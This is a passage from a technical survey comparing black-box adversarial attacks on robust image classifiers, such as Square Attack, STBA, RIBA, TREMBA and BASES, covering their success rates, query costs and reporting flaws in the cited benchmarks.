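| HopSkipJump | 4.5% | 140 | 10.5% | 112 |
| BounceAttack, random start | 3.5% | 141 | 10.5% | 111 |
| BounceAttack, targeted start | 3.5% | 58 | 11.0% | 84 |
| TtBA | 1.5% | 361 | 3.5% | 302 |
| RayS | 20.5% | 290 | 44.5% | 189 |
| ADBA | 20.0% | 211 | 45.0% | 143 |
| DPAttack, fixed block size | 22.5% | 234 | 50.5% | 143 |
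| DPAttack, block size chosen per picture | 21.0% | 205 | 48.5% | 191 |

The query averages cover only successful attacks. The success rates evidently cover only pictures that the model labelled correctly before the attack, since 1.5% is well below the error rate of even the leading robust models on clean pictures.

On CIFAR-10, DPAttack's lead over RayS is at most four pictures out of 200, which could easily be chance. On ImageNet, the better version of DPAttack leads RayS by 12 pictures and ADBA by 11. That version uses whichever block size had the highest average success rate, which an attacker couldn't know in advance. The version that chooses a block size for each picture leads ADBA by seven.

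The gap on ImageNet also depends on the budget:

| ε | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed block size | DPAttack, block size chosen per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.05 | 45.0% | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| 0.10 | 85.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The better version leads by only four pictures at 0.03, which is close to the budget used in training. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, is lower than any in this table. The comparison includes no white-box attack, so it doesn't show how many breakable pictures DPAttack missed.

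DPAttack's advantage is much larger on ordinary networks, especially with few queries. With the block size chosen for each picture, it succeeded on 55.0% of pictures against an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. Within 1,000 queries, the success rates were 97.5% and 93.5%.

The wave-based start is also less useful on the robust network. With a limit of 500 queries, Liu and colleagues tried different starts with both kinds of search:

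| Start, on the robust ImageNet network | Fixed blocks | Runs of signs |
|---|---|---|
| All plus signs | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Wave-based direction | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| Random coloured squares | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Better of waves and squares | 37.0% | 50.5% |

The wave-based start did much worse than the plain one when the search used fixed blocks. It helped only when the search followed the start's runs, and then by just two points. Most of the gain came from having a second direction to choose from.

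Label-only attacks that aim for one particular wrong class are harder to start, because most large changes to an image lead to some other class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes the signs of its starting direction from the difference between the original image and a picture of the target class. On ImageNet, 10.1% of such directions reached the target class at some distance, compared with 0.5% of directions taken from pictures of other classes. GuidedRay tries many varied directions of this kind, then shortens a successful one with RayS's search. Against models defended by adversarial training or TRADES, it had the highest success rate of the six attacks compared, at every limit from 500 to 5,000 queries.

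## Query attacks on defended CIFAR-10 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack's four attacks on every network, both separately and together. Their results allow a fair comparison between query-based and gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, because all four attacks had the same 10,000 test images and the same perturbation budget. Square Attack, the only one without access to gradients, had 5,000 queries per image.

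### Square Attack beside the white-box attacks

The table shows the accuracy that remains after each attack. The last column gives the number of images on which Square Attack succeeded, divided by the number on which at least one of the four attacks succeeded.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Share found by Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
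| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 76% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% | 75% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 80% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 79% |
| *Fast is better than free* | 83.34% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% | 75% |

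On Mądry and colleagues' network, Square Attack broke 3,404 pictures and the four attacks together broke 4,310. An attacker who could only read scores therefore found about four fifths of the known adversarial examples. On Carmon and colleagues' network, Square Attack broke only 25.7% of the correctly labelled pictures, but the four attacks together broke only 33.6%. Most of the pictures that survived Square Attack also survived the white-box attacks.

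The share is similar on other sound defences. For 18 of the L∞ networks in this part of the study, AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by less than ten points, if at all. On these, Square Attack found between 66% and 81% of the breakable pictures, and more than 74% on all but two. Better settings would probably raise the share a little. Yatsura and colleagues improved on Square Attack's original schedule by at most 2.8 points after 5,000 queries, and a gain of that size would raise the share on Mądry and colleagues' network from 79% to about 85%.

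Square Attack can miss many more adversarial examples on weaker defences. It left the Adversarial Interpolation network with 66.88% accuracy and Carmon and colleagues' network with 66.63%, although the two networks' accuracies under AutoAttack differed by 23 points. A network by Chan and colleagues had 71.43% accuracy under Square Attack, the highest of the 25 networks tested at 8/255, but its 0.26% under AutoAttack was among the lowest in the study.

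Randomness also makes score-based search less effective. Croce and Hein adapted Square Attack to randomised defences by averaging 20 model outputs at each of 1,000 steps, for a total of 20,000 queries. On a randomised ensemble by Wang, Shi and Osher, it lowered accuracy only from 82.39% to 78.61%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 45.56%, so Square Attack fooled the model on about a tenth as many images.

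### How the norm and the budget change the result

Square Attack does worse under an L2 budget on robust networks too. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 perturbations, it succeeded on between 44% and 50% of the images that AutoAttack broke at a budget of 0.5.

The size of the budget can matter even more. Croce and Hein tested JEM-0, a classifier that also learns how likely each picture is, at two L∞ budgets:

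| Budget for JEM-0 | Clean accuracy | After Square Attack | After AutoAttack | Share found by Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 92.82% | 89.52% | 42.55% | 7% |
| 8/255 | 92.82% | 73.12% | 6.36% | 23% |

Doubling the budget gave Square Attack six times as many successes and AutoAttack about 70% more. JEM-0 wasn't adversarially trained, so the ratio may differ for the networks on RobustBench. But a query attack's success rate at one budget is a poor guide to its rate at another, even on the same network.

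### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks, of which 16 use the model's scores and 13 use only its predicted label. The CIFAR-10 targets were four ordinary networks and two WideResNet-28-10s adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 8/255.

The L∞ budget was 0.03 (7.65/255), close to RobustBench's. The L2 budget was 3. If that also applied to CIFAR-10, it was six times RobustBench's, so the L2 results are not comparable with RobustBench's. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries to produce any wrong label, or 100,000 to produce a chosen one. Success rates cover only images the network initially labelled correctly, and query averages cover only successful attacks.

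Zheng and colleagues list the two robust networks' clean accuracies as 60.75% and 62.80%, but these are probably robust accuracies entered by mistake. The same table gives 89.69% for another adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, which matches the clean accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' network. Using the lower figures to convert a success rate into robust accuracy would make the result far too low.

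The query results for CIFAR-10 are on the project's website, but the paper analyses only ImageNet. It compares ordinary models with two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. Among the score-based attacks, MCG, which combines queries with surrogate models, had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries on both kinds of network. Its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower on the defended models.

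The ranking of attacks that use only labels seems to change when the model is defended. On an ordinary ResNet-50, CISA, which also uses a surrogate, did best in every setting. Against the defences, Zheng and colleagues report that RayS and SFA, both random searches, did best, with success rates above 70%. Three attacks that estimate gradients reached about 40%, and two older ones often failed on every image.

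These rates are surprisingly high for targeted attacks on robust models. A targeted success is also an untargeted one, so untargeted attacks could succeed on more than 70% of the attacked pictures. AutoAttack breaks only 45.4% of the pictures that the 2020 ResNet-50 on RobustBench labels correctly, but its perturbation limit there is 4/255, about half of BlackboxBench's. The models also differ, so the gap doesn't show that the query attacks found adversarial examples AutoAttack would miss.

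Zheng and colleagues also observe that adversarial training lowers the success rate while leaving query counts close to those for an ordinary network. Those counts are averages over successful attacks only, so they don't show that a robust network takes as few queries to attack.

The BlackboxBench leaderboard includes CIFAR-10 results for six transfer attacks. The attacks were apparently prepared on a VGG-19, which they fooled on 97% to 99% of pictures. They succeeded on 56% to 74% of pictures against an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but on only 4.3% to 4.5% against an adversarially trained network of the same design. The success rates on the robust network are too close together to show which attack is best.

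If the robust network is the one from Carmon and colleagues, as its clean accuracy suggests, these attacks succeeded on only about an eighth of the images known to be breakable. Square Attack succeeded on about three quarters. An attacker with an ordinary surrogate would therefore break many more images by sending queries.

It is less clear how much queries add to a stronger transfer attack. *TransferBench*, a 2025 comparison with 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, covers attacks that use several surrogates and refine the result with queries. Its targets include robust models, and it finds that the refinement helps little or not at all. This seems to conflict with BlackboxBench's good results for MCG, but the choice of surrogates could explain the difference, since TransferBench was designed to test less favourable combinations of surrogate and target.

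### A success rate of 93% under another threat model

Some papers report much higher success rates on robust CIFAR-10 models. Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, describe an attack that made four such networks misclassify more than 90% of the pictures. The attack moves fine detail around within the picture instead of adding noise.

STBA first blurs the image slightly and subtracts the blurred version from the original, leaving the fine detail, which is mostly edges and texture. It then gives every pixel a small displacement, takes that pixel's detail from the displaced position, and adds the blurred image back. If the displaced position falls between pixels, STBA uses a weighted average of the nearest four.

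To find good displacements, STBA queries the model with ten random variations at a time, estimates from the scores which direction helps, and moves that way. Its loss combines the margin with a penalty for moving neighbouring pixels differently. With 1,000 queries on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, moving the fine detail, as STBA does, succeeded on 99.4% of pictures, compared with 31.4% for moving the blurred part.

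STBA limits how far detail can move but not how much a colour value can change. Consider a row of four pixels with an edge in the middle, in a picture where every row is the same. For simplicity, suppose the blur gives half the weight to the pixel itself and a quarter to each neighbour in the row:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
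| Blurred | 50 | 87.5 | 162.5 | 200 |
| Fine detail | 0 | −37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |

If pixel 3 takes its detail from a tenth of a pixel to the left, the detail falls from 37.5 to 30 and the pixel changes by 7.5 colour levels. A shift of a fifth of a pixel changes it by 15 levels and a shift of a whole pixel by 75, while the RobustBench budget allows eight. A shift in a flat area changes nothing, so STBA can make large changes at edges while leaving most of the picture almost untouched.

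The displacement limit starts at 0.1 and rises during the attack, so longer attacks may change a picture more. Liu and colleagues do not give the final limit. They describe their experiments as L∞ attacks, but their algorithm does not enforce an L∞ budget.

The table compares the success rates of STBA and six other attacks on an ordinary ResNet-56 and two robust networks. One robust network is from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020), and the other is TRADES.

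| Attack | What it changes | ResNet-56, 1,000 queries | Wang network, 1,000 | Wang network, 10,000 | TRADES, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | colours, by up to 0.05 | 97.14% | 13.32% | 20.67% | 26.35% |
| NP-Attack | colours, by up to 0.05 | 94.31% | 8.79% | 20.38% | 27.37% |
| Accelerated SignHunter | colours, by up to 0.05 | 98.44% | 22.13% | 22.42% | 36.77% |
| AdvFlow | colours, by up to 0.05 | 69.19% | 33.58% | 54.82% | 63.84% |
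| RS_Attack | a patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 62.79% | 24.10% | 25.12% | 38.61% |
| DifAttack | colours, with help from a surrogate | 99.13% | 20.79% | 43.50% | 52.22% |
| STBA | positions of fine detail | 100.00% | 61.53% | 93.27% | 98.14% |

The columns mix at least three threat models. Even the attacks that add noise have a budget of 0.05 (12.75/255), about 60% more than the 8/255 that RobustBench allows, so none of the columns shows robust accuracy at that budget.

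At a budget of 0.031, AutoAttack breaks 37.5% of the pictures that the TRADES network labels correctly, which leaves a robust accuracy of 53.08%. If all of STBA's successes stayed within that budget, robust accuracy would be about 1.6%. Years of white-box attacks have changed the 53.08% figure very little, so a hidden weakness of this size is extremely unlikely. STBA almost certainly succeeds by making changes that the benchmark excludes.

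The Square Attack baseline also looks too weak. Croce and Hein's version succeeded on 30.0% of the pictures that the TRADES model labelled correctly, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 and 5,000 queries. Liu and colleagues report only 26.35%, despite a larger budget and twice as many queries. Their figure is also lower for the network from *Fast is better than free*, at 34.05% against Croce and Hein's 36.0%. Different settings, a smaller budget than the one stated, or a different way of counting could explain the lower figures.

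The paper's results for RS_Attack against an ordinary MobileNetV2 are also hard to explain. The attack succeeded on 82.32% of pictures with 1,000 queries but on only 62.49% with 10,000, and extra queries should not make an attack that much worse.

The attacks rank very differently on the ordinary and robust networks. AdvFlow is second from last on the ResNet-56 but second on both robust networks, while Square Attack falls from fourth to sixth on the Wang network at 1,000 queries. AdvFlow may do better on robust networks because it changes the image's representation inside a separate generative network instead of changing the pixels directly. But the doubts about the Square Attack figures make the size of the change in ranking uncertain.

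Liu and colleagues argue reasonably for a different threat model, in which an attack is judged by what people can see. On ImageNet, STBA's pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 37.3 decibels, compared with 26.2 for Square Attack. These ratios correspond to typical changes of about 3.5 and 12.5 colour levels. However, AdvFlow did better than STBA on three of the nine quality measures, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their pictures have jagged distortions.

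The experiment is good evidence that training against small colour changes doesn't protect a network from small displacements, even when the attacker has no access to gradients. It can't show whether STBA searches better than Square Attack. To test that, Liu and colleagues would have to limit the colour changes in every STBA picture to 8/255, or let the other attacks move detail as freely as STBA does.

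### RIBA on a leading model

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, did test their attack within the benchmark's budget. Their method, RIBA, trains two small learners from scratch for each picture. The "actor" is a set of normal distributions, one for each colour value, from which the attack draws perturbations. The "critic" is a very small network that learns to predict how well a perturbation will work. The reward is

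R = max_{k≠y} log p_k − log p_y

where p_y is the model's probability for the correct class and p_k the probability for a wrong one. The logarithm makes small changes in a low probability count for more. Without it, attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network took 579 queries on average instead of 107.

After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times, using stored replies from earlier queries. The actor can therefore learn from the critic's predictions without sending more queries to the target. A formula keeps the perturbation within the budget by squeezing every change into the range from −ε to ε.

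Krone and colleagues first attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 at 8/255, using all 9,498 test pictures that it labelled correctly. Both RIBA and Square Attack succeeded on every picture, but RIBA needed 107 queries on average and Square Attack 147. They then attacked a WideResNet-82-8 by Bartoldson and colleagues, one of the top models on RobustBench, with up to 10,000 queries per picture:

| Attack on the robust network | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
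|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 13% | not applicable | not applicable |
| PGD, up to 10,000 steps | 18% | not applicable | not applicable |
| RIBA | 18% | 1,117 | 414 |

RIBA matched PGD without using gradients. This is a good result, since the known ceiling for the same group's leading model is 21.3% of correctly labelled pictures. But Krone and colleagues attacked only 100 pictures, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points. They also didn't run AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, so the number of breakable pictures in the sample is unknown.

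The RIBA paper didn't test Square Attack on the robust network either. If 21.3% of the pictures were breakable and Square Attack found 77% of those, as it typically did in Croce and Hein's study, it would succeed on about 16 of the 100. A difference of two pictures between the attacks would be too small to show which is better. RIBA's lead on the ordinary network therefore doesn't establish how it compares with Square Attack on robust ones.

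Other recent work on query attacks has the same gap. Roith and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet networks and a robust MNIST model, and DPAttack's result on a robust CIFAR-10 network has no stated budget. Testing new attacks on even a few hundred images at 8/255, and running AutoAttack and Square Attack on the same images, would make the new attacks much easier to compare.

RIBA's successful attacks on the robust model also took about ten times as many queries as those on the ordinary network. The 82 failed attacks used another 820,000 queries, bringing the total to about 840,000, or nearly 47,000 per successful attack. At Clarifai's 2018 price, each success would cost about $112, compared with 26 cents on the ordinary network.

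## Black-box attacks on defended ImageNet models

Black-box attacks that fool ordinary ImageNet networks on 80% or 90% of pictures often succeed on fewer than 5% when the network is adversarially trained. Djilani and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They ran such attacks on defended models from RobustBench, using 5,000 pictures and the leaderboard's perturbation budget of 4/255. Researchers had mostly developed these attacks on undefended networks and with larger budgets. *TransferBench* similarly criticizes earlier tests of attacks that use several surrogates.

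The summary of RobustBlack mentions 13 attacks and eight defences, but the study covers 14 attacks and nine defended models:

- Salman and colleagues' ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2, from 2020
- Singh and colleagues' small vision transformer with a ConvStem
- ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXt-L, Swin-B and Swin-L from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*
- the ImageNet version of MixedNUTS, which joins a robust Swin-L to an ordinary ConvNeXt

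Ten of the attacks use only a surrogate. Square Attack and SignFlip use only queries, up to 1,000 per picture. TREMBA and BASES use both. SignFlip receives only the predicted label. It starts from a change large enough to alter the label, then repeatedly shrinks it and reverses the signs of a few randomly chosen values to find a smaller change that still gives a wrong label.

RobustBlack defines an attack's success rate as the share of all images whose label changes, but its published figures evidently cover only images that the model first labelled correctly. For the robust ResNet-50, RobustBench's accuracies imply that AutoAttack succeeds on 45.4% of correctly labelled images and 29.1% of all images. Djilani and colleagues report 43.84%, which is closer to the first figure. One of their transfer attacks also has a success rate of 0.51% on Swin-L with every random seed, which no whole number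 of images out of 5,000 can give.

### Transfer attacks and LGV

Most of the ten transfer attacks are variations on MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to PGD:

g_t = μ g_{t−1} + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_t)

Here L is the surrogate's loss, and dividing by the L1 norm gives every step's gradient the same total size. Djilani and colleagues set μ to 1, so the attack adds up all the scaled gradients so far. If the scaled gradient for one colour value is 3, then 2, then −1, PGD reverses direction at the third step, while MI-FGSM continues because the sum is still positive. Summing the gradients makes the attack less likely to follow a quirk of the surrogate's loss at one point. The attacks took ten steps of 2/255 and clipped the changes to keep them within the budget.

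Other attacks alter the surrogate's input or the gradient computed through it. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the picture, Admix blends in other pictures, and TI-FGSM blurs the gradient so that neighbouring pixels tend to change in the same direction. VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM also use gradients from slightly altered copies of the picture. SGM and Ghost Networks alter the surrogate's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. UAP instead looks for a single perturbation that works on most pictures.

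*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) changes the surrogate's weights instead. The attacker starts with a fully trained network and trains it for five to ten more passes through the data at a high, constant learning rate. The high rate keeps the weights from settling, and the attacker saves a copy of them several times per pass. The attack then computes each gradient step on a different copy, so a step takes no more computation than it would with one network.

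Gubri and colleagues attribute the benefit to broader loss peaks. The attacker looks for an image at a peak of the surrogate's loss, but the target's loss surface is slightly different. If the peak is narrow, even a small shift between the two surfaces leaves the image at a low point of the target's loss. The extra training finds weights in a flatter region, and adversarial examples made with those weights lie on broader peaks.

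Their results on undefended networks do at least support the value of the extra training. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the basic attack fooled a separately trained ResNet-50 on 45.3% of pictures. Adding random noise to the surrogate's weights raised this to 60.6%, and LGV raised it to 95.4%. LGV was much less successful against Inception v3, which has a very different design, but its success rate of 25.3% was still well above the basic attack's 5.3%.

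### TREMBA searches a compressed space

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, use a surrogate to reduce the number of directions that a query attack has to search. They train a generator with two parts. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder D turns z into a perturbation:

δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

The tanh function returns values between −1 and 1, so δ stays within the budget. The attacker trains the generator until its perturbations fool the surrogate, then leaves the generator fixed and queries the target to find a z that fools it.

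At each step, TREMBA draws b random points ν_k around the current z, decodes each into a perturbation, and queries the target. If L_k is the margin loss for point k, σ the spread of the points and η the step size, the update is

z ← z − (η / bσ²) · Σ L_k (ν_k − z)

This moves z away from points where the correct class has a large lead. In one published comparison, z had 1,568 entries, about 1% of the 150,528 colour values in a photograph. The search is also more likely to try useful changes, because the generator has already learned patterns that fool a network. On four ordinary ImageNet networks at a budget just under 8/255, TREMBA always succeeded and needed 61 to 183 queries on average, compared with 872 to 1,255 for a similar search over the colour values.

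Djilani and colleagues gave TREMBA 200 rounds of 20 queries, or about 4,000 per picture.

### BASES adjusts a group of surrogates

BASES searches an even smaller space. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, give each of N surrogates a weight w_i, with all the weights adding up to 1. They then run PGD on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

L(δ) = Σ w_i L_i(x + δ)

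BASES sends the resulting image to the target model. If the image doesn't fool the target, the attack raises one surrogate's weight, runs PGD again, and queries the target with the new image. It does the same with that weight lowered, and keeps whichever version brings the target closer to an error.

Suppose three surrogates each have a weight of 0.33. Raising the first weight by 0.1 and rescaling gives about 0.39, 0.30 and 0.30, while lowering it gives 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37. If the correct class leads by 1.4 on the picture made with the first set of weights and by 0.9 on the picture made with the second, BASES keeps the second set and moves on to another surrogate. The smaller lead suggests that the target resembles the other two networks more than the first.

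With 20 surrogates and a budget of 16/255, BASES made three ordinary ImageNet networks assign a chosen wrong label to 95.9% to 99.7% of pictures, using 1.8 to 3.0 queries on average. Each query still took a lot of computation to prepare, at 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Djilani and colleagues ran BASES with ten surrogates and 20 rounds of weight changes. Their budget table lists 2,000 model calls, but these go to the surrogates, and the target receives a few dozen queries at most. They also get the name wrong in an appendix and describe BASES as a boundary attack, although their settings match Cai and colleagues' method.

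BASES attacks a target by combining surrogate models, so it can be less effective when the target differs from them. Cai and colleagues reused a fixed sequence of BASES images on six ordinary networks and fooled all but one nearly every time. The exception was ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer that differed from most of the surrogates, on which the success rate was only 63%. An adversarially trained target is likely to be even harder to fool if every surrogate is an ordinary network.

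### Results at the RobustBench budget

The table gives success rates on the nine defended models, with ordinary networks as surrogates:

| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | TI-FGSM | LGV | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (2020) | 50.53% | 1.28% | 2.26% | 2.27% | 2.36% | 4.06% |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 43.84% | 1.68% | 2.81% | 2.92% | 2.83% | 3.56% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (2020) | 42.87% | 1.34% | 2.78% | 2.58% | 2.35% | 3.22% |
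| ViT-S with ConvStem | 34.76% | 0.89% | 1.69% | 1.53% | 1.55% | 1.54% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 0.63% | 0.97% | 0.92% | 1.38% | 1.34% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 0.37% | 0.79% | 0.91% | 0.96% | 1.14% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 0.56% | 1.14% | 1.03% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 0.49% | 1.07% | 1.07% | 1.16% | 1.47% |
| MixedNUTS | 25.48% | 2.03% | 1.76% | 2.57% | 4.77% | 2.94% |

All ten transfer attacks had success rates below 3% on every defended model. On an ordinary ResNet-50, LGV succeeded on 90.11% of images, TREMBA on 89.56% and BASES on 81.08%. LGV's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 is 2.92% in one table and 1.33% in another, but both are far below its rate on the ordinary model.

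The surrogate probably contributed little to some of the few successes. Against the robust ResNet-50, UAP succeeded on 1.02% of images even though it adds the same perturbation to every image, while MI-FGSM, which makes a new perturbation for each image, succeeded on 1.68%. Many of these images may lie so close to the decision boundary that a wide range of small changes would change the predicted label.

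Square Attack did far better with 1,000 queries, succeeding on 16.05% of images against the robust ResNet-50 and 8.65% against Swin-L. AutoAttack broke 43.84% and 25.98%, so Square Attack's success rate was about 37% of AutoAttack's on the ResNet-50 and 33% on Swin-L. On sound CIFAR-10 defences this ratio was usually about three quarters, but with 5,000 queries and much smaller images. Yatsura and colleagues' tests on another robust ImageNet ResNet-50 also suggest that the query limit matters, because the ratio was much higher after 5,000 queries than after 500.

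A simple explanation for Square Attack's lower success rate on Swin-L than on the ResNet-50 is that Swin-L has fewer breakable pictures. AutoAttack's success rate is 41% lower on Swin-L and Square Attack's is 46% lower, so the number of breakable pictures accounts for most of the difference. Djilani and colleagues say that Square Attack struggles against the stronger defences because their decision boundaries differ from the surrogate's, but this can't be the reason, since Square Attack doesn't use a surrogate.

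It is less clear how much adversarial training reduced Square Attack's success in this study. RobustBlack reports a success rate of 79.04% on an ordinary ResNet-50. One passage gives the budget for this figure as 16/255, but another compares it with the robust network's 16% at 4/255. The smaller budget is more plausible. At 12.75/255, Andriushchenko and colleagues fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every picture with an average of 73 queries, so a limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped at most about 7% of the attacks. At 4/255 the average was 652, and the same limit would have stopped many more.

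Models that resist AutoAttack better also tend to resist black-box attacks better. The four models from *A Comprehensive Study* have lower attack success rates than Salman and colleagues' three in every column. Within each group, though, larger networks do not consistently resist black-box attacks better. Djilani and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns from newer defences, but success rates this low leave little room for improvement. Swin-L labels roughly 3,950 of the 5,000 pictures correctly, so a difference of 0.1 points is about four pictures.

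### Larger budgets, more steps and more queries

Djilani and colleagues also raised the budget to 8/255 and 16/255:

| Attack | Robust ResNet-50, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Swin-L, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1.68% | 3.56% | 11.24% | 0.56% | 1.25% | 3.43% |
| TI-FGSM | 2.81% | 5.62% | 17.95% | 1.14% | 2.43% | 6.84% |
| LGV | 2.92% | 5.59% | 15.45% | 1.03% | 1.92% | 4.84% |
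| BASES | 2.83% | 5.09% | 13.76% | 1.26% | 2.18% | 4.79% |
| TREMBA | 3.56% | 9.52% | 32.67% | 1.25% | 4.02% | 16.41% |

Quadrupling the budget helps TREMBA most, raising its success rate about ninefold on the ResNet-50 and thirteenfold on Swin-L. Even at 16/255, the defended networks resist attacks far better than the ordinary ResNet-50, on which LGV, BASES and TREMBA each succeed on more than 99% of pictures. With standard settings, only TREMBA, Square Attack and SignFlip, which all use replies from the target, exceeded 20% success on Salman and colleagues' networks at this budget.

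The ranking of the transfer attacks also changes. Only UAP does worse than TI-FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-50, but at 16/255 TI-FGSM is the best pure transfer attack on eight of the nine defended models. The exception is MixedNUTS, which contains an ordinary network. TI-FGSM blurs the gradient, which removes fine patterns from the perturbation, and adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to fine patterns than ordinary ones, as Yin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. This would explain why TI-FGSM does relatively well on them.

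Huang and Zhang noticed a similar pattern with AutoZOOM, a query attack whose perturbations vary slowly across the image. It did much worse than their other baselines on ordinary ImageNet networks, but on a defended one it did better than all of them except TREMBA. They suspected that its low-frequency perturbations were the reason.

Extra gradient steps helped little. Going from 10 to 50 steps at 16/255 raised MI-FGSM's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 from 11.24% to 13.27% and TI-FGSM's from 17.95% to 20.32%. On Swin-L, some attacks became weaker, including Admix, which fell from 5.12% to 4.43%. More steps fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate, which doesn't help if the target responds to different changes.

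Queries helped TREMBA more than BASES. RobustBlack's query-budget table also uses 16/255:

| Target | TREMBA | TREMBA, double queries | BASES | BASES, double queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 32.67% | 37.78% | 13.76% | 14.05% |
| Swin-L | 16.41% | 20.46% | 4.79% | 4.99% |

Djilani and colleagues ran TREMBA for four times as many rounds against the robust ResNet-50 at the leaderboard's budget of 4/255, using about 16,000 queries per image. Its success rate rose only from 3.56% to 5.24%. When they quadrupled the PGD steps inside BASES, its success rate fell slightly, from 2.83% to 2.56%. Stopping these attacks too early therefore does not fully explain their low success rates at this budget.

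### Robust surrogates

The attacker's choice of surrogate makes a much larger difference. Djilani and colleagues repeated 11 of the attacks with robust surrogates, mainly Peng and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2. For the attacks that use one surrogate, they compared the results with those from an ordinary WideResNet-101-2. The budget was again 4/255.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50: ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate | Robust ResNet-18: ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate | Swin-L: ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
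|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62% | 15.96% | 0.98% | 12.44% | 0.51% | 8.94% |
| Admix | 64.75% | 15.22% | 1.88% | 14.40% | 0.93% | 8.21% |
| Ghost Networks | 49.36% | 17.95% | 1.13% | 14.15% | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| LGV | 87.39% | 81.34% | 2.17% | 2.78% | 1.10% | 1.57% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 67.54% | 4.06% | 10.58% | 1.25% | 4.40% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 17.94% | 2.36% | 11.95% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

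Using robust surrogates raised BASES's success rate on Swin-L from 1.26% to 12.55%, but lowered it on the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.08% to 17.94%. Mądry and colleagues had found years earlier that robust surrogates help against a robust CIFAR-10 target, and Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better when the surrogate and target have similar training.

RobustBlack reports an average gain of 6.49 percentage points on robust targets in one place. Elsewhere it reports 6.42 and calls this the largest gain. Its detailed tables cover 11 attacks on four robust targets and give an average of 6.46. The largest single gain is 13 points, for Ghost Networks on the robust ResNet-18.

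The likely reason is that robust networks have similar gradients. For a small change, a single-step transfer attack raises the target's loss by approximately

ε · ∇L_target · sign(∇L_surrogate)

The contributions all add up if the two gradients have the same sign at every colour value, but mostly cancel if the signs match at only about half the values. Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 pictures. They found that the gradients of robust targets agreed more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the networks had very different designs and sizes. Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to the changes that fool ordinary networks, so an attack on an ordinary surrogate uses its budget on changes that have little effect on a robust target.

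LGV gains almost nothing from a robust surrogate because its extra training destroys the robustness. Djilani and colleagues used AutoAttack to test ten of the sets of weights this training produced, and all had a robust accuracy of 0%. Ten versions of the same surrogate made by Ghost Networks averaged 51.54%. The extra training in effect turned the robust surrogate into an ordinary one, which also explains why LGV still fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.34% of pictures. An attacker could probably avoid this by using adversarial training for the extra passes too, but that would take much more computation.

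The BASES result on Swin-L may somewhat overstate the attack's strength. Its robust surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller network of the same design from the same research group, and an attacker wouldn't normally have a model so similar to the target. But MI-FGSM still reached 8.94% using only Peng and colleagues' network, a convolutional model from another group, so the similarity between Swin-B and Swin-L can explain at most part of the improvement.

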